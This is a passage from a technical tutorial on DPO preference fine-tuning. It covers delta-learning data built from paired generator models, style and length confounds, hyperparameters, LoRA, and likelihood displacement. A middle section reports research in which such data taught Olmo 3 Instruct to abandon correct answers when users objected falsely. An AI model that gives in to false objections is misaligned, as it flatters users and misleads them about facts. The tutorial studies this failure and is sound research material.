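| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The last two rows are best read as a tie, because Geng and colleagues picked their 63.4 as the best of several random seeds, a practice they took from Tülu 3, and the 0.4 gap is small beside the gain of about 6 points from either dataset. It is still remarkable that such weak generators matched the original data. The result also shows that on-policy responses aren't essential, since neither Qwen model was the one being trained.

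Labelling pairs by model size worked surprisingly well. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of these pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave a score of 62.9.

The researchers built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, to measure how much contrast is enough, and had GPT-4o rate the responses. Scores after training rose with the rating gap until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training on two of the datasets left the model worse than the SFT checkpoint. Both datasets took their preferred responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and their dispreferred ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of responses that were much better than the trained model's own.

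They also give a theoretical argument, using logistic regression in place of a language model. A student classifier learns to prefer a stronger teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's. The expected update points along the difference between the two teachers' normalised weight vectors. Suppose the stronger teacher's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the correct one, and the weaker teacher's has 0.1. Their difference then has a component of 0.2 in the correct direction, even if the student is already better than both. The rest of the difference is error, but in high dimensions, randomly oriented errors are nearly perpendicular to the student's own and rarely do much harm. The argument therefore depends on the teachers' errors not consistently pointing in a direction that hurts the student.

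The team behind the open model Olmo 3 used the idea at larger scale, with a dataset of 200,000 prompts. They found that more SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B made their reasoning model worse. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the same traces became useful as preferred responses when paired with traces from Qwen3 0.6B. The team couldn't use the usual pool of generators because few models with open reasoning traces existed. According to Lambert, the developers of SmolLM3, a small open model, arrived at the same Qwen3 pairing independently.

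### The case against a single pair of generators

Two models from the same family differ in more than quality. One may use more bullet points, write longer answers or agree with users more readily. If one model writes every preferred response and the other every dispreferred response, all of these differences correlate with the labels.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, make this precise. Let $p_c$ be the share of the preferred model's responses that have some feature, such as a bulleted list, and $p_r$ the share for the dispreferred model. If the features occur independently, a classifier that looks only at this feature and guesses on ties identifies the preferred response with accuracy

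$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones. If lists appear in 80% of one model's responses and 30% of the other's, a classifier that checks only for lists can tell preferred from rejected responses with 75% accuracy. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy. Using many models makes lists less informative, because a model that often uses them will write some of the preferred responses and some of the rejected ones.

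They tested the consequences on an existing dataset of judged responses from many models, keeping its prompts but regenerating the responses with a single pair of models for each new version. For OLMo2-1B-SFT, which the dataset was designed for, the original data raised the average benchmark score by 4.80 points. Five single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average. One of them, which used the same Qwen3 32B and 0.6B models as Olmo 3, with reasoning switched off, raised it by 0.67 points.

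For four other models, they also tried pairs from nine generators, ranked by benchmark scores instead of by a judge:

| Trained model | Single pairs (average) | Nine generators, no judge | Original judged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

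Diversity alone helped three of the four, but those three gained only about a fifth to a half as much as they did from judged data.

Length explains part of the problem. In the Qwen3 pairs, the preferred response was longer about 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. The OLMo2 pairs had no such bias but still did poorly. The researchers suspect style is the cause here, because a classifier given only formatting features could reliably tell preferred from rejected responses on mathematics problems. They didn't remove these features and retrain, so the evidence is indirect.

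These results seem to conflict with those of Geng and colleagues. However, Curci and colleagues didn't test the Qwen 2.5 pair that had matched the Tülu 3 data, and in that pair the preferred responses were on average slightly shorter than the dispreferred ones. That pair may have had fewer harmful differences. If so, the delta learning recipe can work well, but a developer can't tell from model sizes alone whether it will work for a given pair.

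Benchmarks can also miss behaviors that a model learns from the models that generated its training responses. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often models that had answered a factual question correctly switched to a wrong answer after the user objected. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

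The DPO data for that model combined 125,000 pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, 125,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. Training only on the Qwen3 pairs gave a rate of 35%. Swapping the labels on those pairs, so that the smaller model's responses were preferred, gave 0.6%. Training only on the pairs labelled by GPT-4.1 produced less than half of the full increase.

Reading the data wouldn't have revealed the problem, because only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model caving in to a false objection. But Qwen3 32B caves in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 models trained on data from different pairs of generators, the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Filtering out suspicious examples barely helped, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly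 over the whole dataset.

On this evidence, the safer default is to use judged responses from a varied pool of models, including some from the SFT checkpoint. *Olmo 3* reports that judged and single-pair data gave complementary gains in its Instruct model, so single-pair data can be a useful addition. Before training on single-pair data, a developer should compare the two models that generated it on any behaviour that matters, including behaviours the prompts never mention. Developers can also test how well length and formatting alone predict the preference labels. If they predict the labels well, DPO can lower its loss by learning those features. Some developers also filter pairs by how similar the two responses' embeddings are, to limit how far response probabilities fall during training.

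### Unpaired labels and ties

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single responses instead of comparing pairs. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) is a variant of DPO for such data. It compares each response's implicit reward with a baseline estimated from the policy's drift from the reference model, then pushes good responses above the baseline and bad ones below it. Weighting the two kinds of label separately helps when one is much more common. If the data already contain reliable pairs, splitting them into separate labels loses the information that both responses answered the same prompt.

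Bradley–Terry has no outcome for a tie. The simplest treatment is to drop tied pairs, and the Tülu 3 procedure does this automatically by taking the dispreferred response only from those with a lower mean rating. A developer can instead include the pair in both orders. For a margin $u$, the average loss is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(u) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-u)$$

which is lowest at $u = 0$. The pair then holds the two responses at the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. That is sensible if the reference model has no strong preference between them, and unhelpful if it strongly favours one for no good reason.

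### The reference model, and training without one

The reference model should normally be the checkpoint the policy starts from, so that the loss begins at 0.693. If the loss starts at any other value, the two models differ, usually because of a mistake such as loading the wrong checkpoint or leaving dropout on.

Starting from a model that has had SFT on similar text also helps. If no SFT model exists, the DPO paper recommends first fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which brings the reference model closer to the data.

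The reference model never changes, so a program can compute its log-probabilities once and save them. Each pair needs only two numbers, which take about 2 megabytes for the 271,409 pairs of Tülu 3. According to Lambert, training without the reference model in memory cuts peak memory use by about half. The reduction will be smaller when all the weights are trained, because gradients and optimiser state then take much more memory than a second copy of the model. The saved values are valid only for the same tokens, so they must be recomputed if the chat template or truncation length changes.

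ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) needs no reference model at all. It adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss, so that one stage replaces two. Lambert gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{1-\pi_\theta(y)}$$

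where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference term. In practice $\pi_\theta(y)$ here is a per-token average, since the probability of a whole response is too small for its odds to differ from it. If the averages are 0.6 for the preferred response and 0.5 for the other, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the preference term is $-\log 0.6 = 0.511$ before multiplying by $\lambda$. The SFT loss keeps the preferred text likely, but nothing ties the policy to its starting point.

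Changing the loss doesn't fix problems in the preference data. Blank and colleagues trained six models on the Olmo 3 preference pairs, using KTO, ORPO and four other variants, and all six gave in to false objections at least as often as the DPO model.

### Beta, learning rate and epochs

For the standard loss, a $\beta$ of 0.1 is a common first choice. Recent papers often report 5 or 10, but these values belong to a different loss. *Length-normalised DPO* divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

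$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Developers use length normalisation mainly to counter the growth of responses during training. For a response of 50 tokens, a normalised $\beta$ of 5 multiplies the log-ratio by 0.1, as the standard loss would with $\beta = 0.1$. For a response of 500 tokens, the multiplier is 0.01. Because the scales differ, copying a value of $\beta$ from one loss to the other can easily ruin a training run.

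| Recipe | Loss | $\beta$ | Learning rate | Batch size | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3*, 8B | length-normalised | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | 1 epoch |
| *Tulu 3*, 70B | length-normalised | 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 | 1 epoch |
| Geng and colleagues, 8B | length-normalised | 5 or 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 1 epoch |
| Curci and colleagues, 1B to 8B | length-normalised | 5 or 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | 128 | 1,000 steps |

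The ranges are values the researchers searched. Tülu 3 also raised the learning rate over the first 10% of steps and then lowered it linearly. Its 8-billion-parameter run took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

*Deep-Reporter* (2026), which trains Qwen3-32B to research and write long reports, used a higher learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for one epoch, with the standard loss and $\beta = 0.1$. The final loss was 0.024. If every pair had the same loss, the margin would be about 3.7, which at this $\beta$ is a difference of about 37 between the two log-ratios. The preferred examples were human-curated and the model itself generated the dispreferred ones, so the two sides were probably easy to tell apart, and the low loss is weak evidence that the reports improved.

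Tülu 3 trained its 8-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, needs such a low rate in DPO.

The first is that small changes add up over a response. Suppose both responses have 300 tokens, and training raises each token's log-probability by 0.05 in the preferred response and lowers it by 0.05 in the other, which changes each token's probability by about 5%. The log-ratios become 15 and −15, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 3 and the gradient weight is below 0.05. The policy has fitted the pair with only a small change to each token's probability, and a large step would go far past this point.

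Overshooting also does more damage in DPO than in SFT. SFT only raises the probability of its examples, and its gradient fades as they become likely. Lowering a token's probability has no natural stopping point, as the unlikelihood experiment showed, and the lost probability moves to other text, which may be worse.

AdamW, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients so that each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, even when the loss is small. One epoch over the Tülu 3 pairs takes about 2,120 steps, so at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ no weight is likely to move by more than about 0.001.

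The settings interact and can change the result substantially, as Tülu 3's early trials show. All used the length-normalised loss at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, starting from a model that scored 55.7. After three epochs, the score was 46.8 with $\beta = 2$, 53.4 with $\beta = 5$ and 55.7 with $\beta = 15$, so raising $\beta$ only prevented damage. Stopping after one epoch with $\beta = 5$ improved the score to 57.3. Geng and colleagues usually did slightly better with a subset of their data than with all of it, and the Olmo 3 team tunes dataset size because stopping early helped.

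The best learning rate can change with the data, so new data call for a new search. On one mix, Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model scored 72.7 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 71.2 at 2 × 10⁻⁷. On the final mix, it scored 71.1 at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 74.4 at 2 × 10⁻⁷. Curci and colleagues found that their single-pair data often needed 10⁻⁷, and that 10⁻⁶ could leave a model worse than before training. A reasonable first search for full fine-tuning would try 10⁻⁷, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for one epoch each, saving several checkpoints.

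### Full fine-tuning or LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer parameters. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the inner dimension of the product, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with $r = 16$, $A$ and $B$ together contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Gradients and optimiser state shrink accordingly, which can let a run fit on a single GPU.

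LoRA suits DPO particularly well because the frozen weights are the reference model. $B$ starts at zero, so the policy and reference start out identical. Switching the adapters off recovers the reference without a second copy of the model.

The learning rates in the table above are too low for most LoRA runs. The adapters start with no effect and have few trainable parameters, so developers commonly begin about ten times higher, around 5 × 10⁻⁶, and then try higher values. Full fine-tuning can make changes that a low-rank update can't express. This may not matter for a modest shift in style or behaviour, but a comparison with another method should state whether the DPO baseline used LoRA or full fine-tuning.

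### One training step

With the reference log-probabilities saved, a training step looks like this:

```
for batch in preference_pairs:
    # sum log-probabilities over response tokens only
    pol_w = logprob(policy, batch.prompt, batch.preferred)
    pol_l = logprob(policy, batch.prompt, batch.dispreferred)

    reward_w = beta * (pol_w - batch.ref_w)    # ref_w, ref_l: saved
    reward_l = beta * (pol_l - batch.ref_l)
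    margin   = reward_w - reward_l

    loss = mean(-log_sigmoid(margin))
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
```

Most mistakes happen in `logprob`. It must leave out the prompt and padding tokens. It must also include the token that ends the response, or the model gets no signal about when to stop. Truncated responses cause a similar problem, and Curci and colleagues discarded them.

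In an example pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred response has a log-probability of −50 under the reference model and −48 under the policy. The dispreferred response has a log-probability of −55 under the reference model and −57 under the policy.

| | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −50 | −48 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Dispreferred | −55 | −57 | −2 | −0.2 |

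The margin is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.4) = 0.513$. The gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.4) = 0.401$, down from 0.5 at the start. Multiplying this weight by $\beta$ gives the coefficient on the gradient of each log-probability, which is 0.0401 for the preferred response and −0.0401 for the other.

Suppose the policy had instead given log-probabilities of −52 to the preferred response and −61 to the dispreferred one. The log-ratios would be −2 and −6, and the margin, loss and weight would be the same, but the preferred response would be less likely than before training.

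### What to log

The loss can't distinguish these two cases, so a run needs several other measurements. The first three come from the training step, and are also worth computing on held-out pairs:

- The loss should start at 0.693 and fall. If it falls on the training pairs but rises on held-out ones, the policy is overfitting.
- The margin should grow, along with the share of pairs in which it is positive, often called reward accuracy. Faster isn't always better. Curci and colleagues saw much higher reward accuracy on single-pair data than on judged data, by about 27%, and worse benchmark scores.
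- The log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses need separate curves. Lambert shows a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widens while the preferred log-probability drifts down.
- KL divergence needs fresh samples. At each checkpoint, generate responses to a fixed set of held-out prompts and average their log-ratios. The same average over the training responses doesn't estimate it, because the policy didn't generate them.
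- The length of those samples, in tokens, shows whether responses are growing. The share that hit the generation limit is useful too, since it catches a model that has stopped ending its answers.
- The held-out win rate against the SFT model is the closest of these to the actual goal. The judge should see the responses in random order and, if possible, shouldn't be the model that labelled the training pairs. With 500 prompts and a true rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.

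## When the preferred response becomes less likely

Suppose the reference model gives a preferred response a log-probability of −50 and a dispreferred one −55, and training lowers them to −54 and −63. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.513, the same as in the earlier example, where the preferred response's log-probability rose from −50 to −48. Here, however, training has made the policy about 55 times less likely to write the preferred response.

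The loss, the margin and the reward accuracy depend only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so none of them shows that the preferred response has become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gave the name likelihood displacement to a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss improves. Since probabilities sum to 1, other responses must become more likely. Displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

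### How separating two similar tokens can raise another

At each position, a language model condenses the text so far into a vector called the hidden state. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the dot product of that vector with the hidden state is the token's logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials to get the token's probability.

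A made-up example has a vocabulary of three tokens and a two-dimensional hidden state. The preferred token is "No", the dispreferred one is "Never", and "Yes" appears in neither response. Training moves the hidden state from (1, 0) to (1, 1).

| Token | Output vector | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.47 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
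| Never | (2, −0.5) | 2 | 0.47 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| Yes | (0, 3) | 0 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.55 |

"No" is now nearly three times as likely as "Never", so the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.644 (with $\beta = 0.1$), but the model's most likely answer is "Yes".

The hidden state moves this way because of the gradient. The difference between the log-probabilities of "No" and "Never" equals the difference between their logits, and its gradient with respect to the hidden state is the difference between their output vectors:

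$$(2,\ 0.5) - (2,\ -0.5) = (0,\ 1)$$

What the two tokens have in common cancels out. A step of 1 in the remaining direction raises each token's logit by the second coordinate of its output vector. The logit of "No" rises, but the logit of "Yes" rises six times as much.

A smaller step would have made "No" more likely. Its probability peaks at 0.49 when the hidden state is about (1, 0.31), then drops below its starting value before (1, 0.6). A token loses probability when its logit rises more slowly than the probability-weighted average logit. "Yes" barely affects that average at first, but its influence grows as it becomes more likely. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in a model that handles images and text. The model's implicit reward for preferred responses rose early in DPO training and declined markedly after step 1,000, though the cause may be different.

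Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one prompt with single-token responses, in which training also updates the output vectors. The downward push on the preferred token's probability is stronger when its output vector is more similar to the dispreferred token's, and when the output vectors of other likely tokens point along the difference between the two. The tokens whose vectors point most strongly along that difference gain the most. In all six combinations of model and token pair that the researchers measured, the difference vector was mostly perpendicular to the preferred token's vector. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the parallel part 0.16.

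### Training on a single token

To test this, the researchers trained models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt was a question about whether the model would say a given statement, with one-word answers. Each run had a short SFT stage followed by 100 steps of DPO. The researchers did ten runs with different prompts for each combination of model and answer pair, and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose.

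The preferred token lost probability at some point in every combination. When OLMo-1B trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. When Llama-3-8B trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. Researchers had attributed such drops to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary for a drop, since it also occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model with a single training example and in models that skipped SFT.

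Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by 0.40 on average within five steps. By step 25, however, most of the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space, which means the same as the preferred answer. The reported drops in the preferred answer's probability are the largest between any two steps of a run, so many are measured from a peak reached during training. For example, Gemma-2B's probability for a preferred "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.77, but still ended 0.71 above where it had started. The experiment shows that probability can shift to an opposite answer, but gives little reason to expect the shift to last.

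### CHES: finding the responsible pairs

For longer responses, the hidden states matter as well as the output vectors. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

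A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. If $H_w$ is (3, 1) and $H_l$ is (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If $H_l$ is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. Scoring a dataset takes one forward pass over it and requires no training.

The formula simplifies the theory. In the exact expression, every product of two hidden states has its own coefficient, which can be negative. The researchers set all the coefficients to one because an average of over 69% were positive across the models and datasets they checked. The theory also describes only the immediate direction of change and assumes each hidden state can be adjusted freely.

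Even so, the score predicted displacement well. The researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by CHES score, took five groups of 512 from different points in the ranking, and trained on each separately. In every model, the log-probability of preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, didn't predict the results. Length may explain part of the score's success, because high-scoring pairs often had longer dispreferred responses. A length-normalised version of the score divides the first term by the product of the two lengths and the second by the square of the preferred response's length.

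### Refusal training that made models refuse less

In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, using DPO to train chat models to refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. The researchers took about 370 unsafe prompts, had each model write two responses to each prompt, and used a judge model to label refusals. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

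The models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. The two refusals in each such pair were similar, like "No" and "Never", and DPO trained the model to favor one over the other. The refusal rate also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals.

They compared three remedies. One replaced the pairs with "gold" ones, each containing a refusal and a non-refusal labelled by people. Another kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The last added an SFT term to the loss:

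$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

With small gradient steps on a single pair, this term adds $\lambda\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\rVert^2$ to the rate at which the preferred log-probability changes. The added amount is never negative, so the term pushes the log-probability up, but it may be too weak to prevent a decrease if $\lambda$ is small.

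| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO, filtered by CHES | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

Filtering produced more refusals than the SFT term did, even though the preferred responses still lost a lot of probability. The most likely explanation is that this probability moved to other refusals. A fall in preferred log-probability is therefore a reason to check the model's output, but doesn't show by itself whether training did harm.

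Two details limit how far the results generalize. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate Tülu 3 used for its 8-billion-parameter model, and the researchers picked the largest rate at which the loss still fell. The filtered dataset contained only about 18 pairs, so the model received far fewer updates. Fewer updates could explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. A control run on 18 random pairs would help separate the effect of filtering from that of fewer updates. Filtering worked when the researchers kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals fell again when they kept more.

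### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different explanation, which starts from what happens when training lowers the probability of an already unlikely token. The derivative of $\log \pi(D)$ with respect to the logit of another token $i$ is $-\pi(i)$. A step that lowers $\log\pi(D)$ therefore raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. With a step size of 1:

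| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0.890 |
| B | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.087 |
| C | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.021 |
| D | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

B and C lose almost half of their probability although nothing pushed them down directly. Nearly all the probability goes to A, the token the model already favoured. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the token being lowered is less likely. Off-policy dispreferred responses often contain such unlikely tokens, because the model wouldn't have written those responses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a fuller treatment, notes that the same downward gradients occur in machine unlearning and in some reinforcement learning methods.

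In one study, researchers trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response, including paraphrases of both sides of each pair. Almost all of these probabilities fell during DPO. To find which tokens had gained probability, the researchers gave the model the preferred text and recorded its most likely token at each position. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. The model had become more confident in what it already favoured, which can lead to repetitive text, although eight epochs is much longer than the single epoch now common.

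However, DPO also pushes up the preferred response. Suppose B is the preferred token and D the dispreferred one. Pushing B up changes its logit by +0.85 and those of A, C and D by −0.80, −0.04 and −0.01. Combined with the changes from pushing D down, the net changes are +1 for B, −1 for D, and 0 for A and C. The squeezing cancels, and B's probability rises to 0.33. Razin and colleagues prove that with a fixed hidden state and single-token responses, the preferred token never loses probability. Displacement with single-token responses therefore requires the hidden state to change, as it did in the "No" and "Never" example.

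The cancellation is exact only when both tokens compete at the same position. Once two responses diverge, the model predicts their later tokens from different text, so the upward and downward pushes act on different distributions. Squeezing may well contribute there, and Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated in full responses. The two accounts have different practical implications for on-policy data. Squeezing should be weaker when the model wrote the dispreferred response, because that response is then fairly likely. In the refusal experiment, however, the models had written both responses, and the preferred ones still lost probability. On-policy sampling helps with squeezing but does little about the displacement caused by pairs that are too similar.

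Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the preferred and the dispreferred responses before DPO. This makes the dispreferred responses more likely, so lowering their probability during DPO has a weaker squeezing effect. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the baseline, winning about 47% of comparisons. After both models had four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The gap between the judges makes the size of the benefit uncertain. The method would also be a poor choice for safety data, because it deliberately trains the model to produce bad responses.

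### DPO-Positive and other changes to the loss

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024 for their Smaug models, penalises the policy only when the preferred response falls below its reference probability:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \lambda\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

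In the opening example, the preferred response's log-probability fell by 4. With $\lambda = 1$, the bracket becomes −4 + 8 − 4 = 0, and the loss returns to 0.693, its value before training. In the pair whose preferred response became more likely, the penalty is zero and the loss stays at 0.513, so the two pairs no longer have the same loss.

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the method as a response to DPO's poor results on pairs with a small edit distance, such as two solutions to a maths problem that differ in one number. Pal and colleagues showed in controlled settings that such pairs can cause displacement. Edit distance did not reliably predict displacement on UltraFeedback, but the penalty applies to any pair, whatever its edit distance.

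An SFT term keeps training the policy to make the preferred response more likely even after its probability has risen, whereas the DPO-Positive penalty falls to zero once the response is back at its reference probability. This difference matters for delta-learning data, in which the preferred responses may be worse than the policy's own, because an SFT term would train the model to imitate them.

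Both methods act on the probability of the whole response, but *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. Its method, N-DPO, adds a regularisation term that targets these tokens and keeps the likelihood of the preferred responses about the same throughout training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL penalty in DPO's derivation with other measures of divergence. All of these methods address what happens during training or how the loss treats the preferred response. They don't by themselves fix poor labels or the failures that remain at the exact minimum of the loss.

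### Vocabulary collapse

In extreme cases, the lost probability ends up on a single meaningless token. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four driving decisions. On unseen lists, the model put the best decision first 99.5% of the time. But 89% of the probability lost by other tokens had gone to the fragment "textt", and almost every response the model generated was that fragment repeated. With the same loss function, 14 of 17 base models collapsed, some onto one token and others onto forms of a single word.

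The researchers trace the collapse to a shift in the hidden state that is nearly the same at every position, for every prompt, and for both the preferred and dispreferred response. This shift changes both responses' scores almost equally, so a loss based on the difference between them barely changes. In four collapsing runs, the shift alone lowered both scores by 15 to 65 per token but changed the difference by at most 2.7 in an average list.

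A token overtakes the model's original top token only if the shift raises its logit, relative to the top token's, by more than the original gap between them. In the "No" and "Never" example, the logit for "Yes" started 2 below the logit for "No" and gained 2.5 on it, so "Yes" overtook "No". Interventions support the causal claim. Adding the learned shift to an untrained copy of the base model made the same token dominate on every held-out prompt, while random shifts of equal size didn't. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from the collapsed model's logits reduced degenerate outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

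Standard DPO didn't collapse. The losses differ mainly in how large the margin must be before training mostly stops increasing it. A logistic loss has almost no gradient once the scaled margin reaches about 5. For a loss that averages log-probabilities over tokens, this corresponds to a gap of $5/\beta$ per token. Standard DPO sums over the whole response, so for a response of $|y|$ tokens the gap is only $5/(\beta|y|)$ per token. The next table compares losses on Llama-2-7B with UltraFeedback pairs, including SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages over tokens and has no reference model.

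| Loss | Training budget | Gap demanded per token | Share of lost probability taken by one token | Degenerate samples | Win rate over base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, $\beta = 0.12$ | 1× | 42 | 97% | 99% | 25% |
| Same, with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 86% | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, full fine-tuning | 3× | 2.4 | 27% | 80% | 7% |
| Standard DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1× | 0.3 | 4% | 3% | 68% |
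| Standard DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 3× | 0.3 | 4% | 1% | 66% |

The win rates are based on a reward model's judgments. The SimPO run with the normal budget was damaged in a different way: the lost probability spread thinly over the vocabulary, and the model wrote strings of unrelated words, which checks for repetition miss. Results also depend on the starting model. Starting from a public SFT checkpoint and using its developers' settings, SimPO beat the starting model on 63% of prompts at the normal budget and on 34% at three times that budget.

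These numbers support the earlier warning about copying $\beta$ between losses. The per-token loss with a reference model is essentially length-normalised DPO with $\beta = 0.12$. With Tülu 3's value of 5, the same formula gives a required gap of about 1 per token. Copying $\beta = 0.1$ from a standard DPO recipe into a length-normalised run raises the required gap to 50 per token.

Keeping the preferred response likely doesn't fully prevent the problem under the aggressive per-token loss. After training on the driving data for three times the normal budget, one rare token still held 71% of the lost probability with an SFT term, 78% with N-DPO and 81% with DPO-Positive. But only 2% of samples were degenerate with the SFT term, compared with 18% with N-DPO and 24% with DPO-Positive. Li and colleagues prevented the collapse in four base models by removing the shared shift from the loss and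 penalising it directly. Their results give no reason to make these changes to standard DPO at its usual settings.

### Telling harmless displacement from harmful

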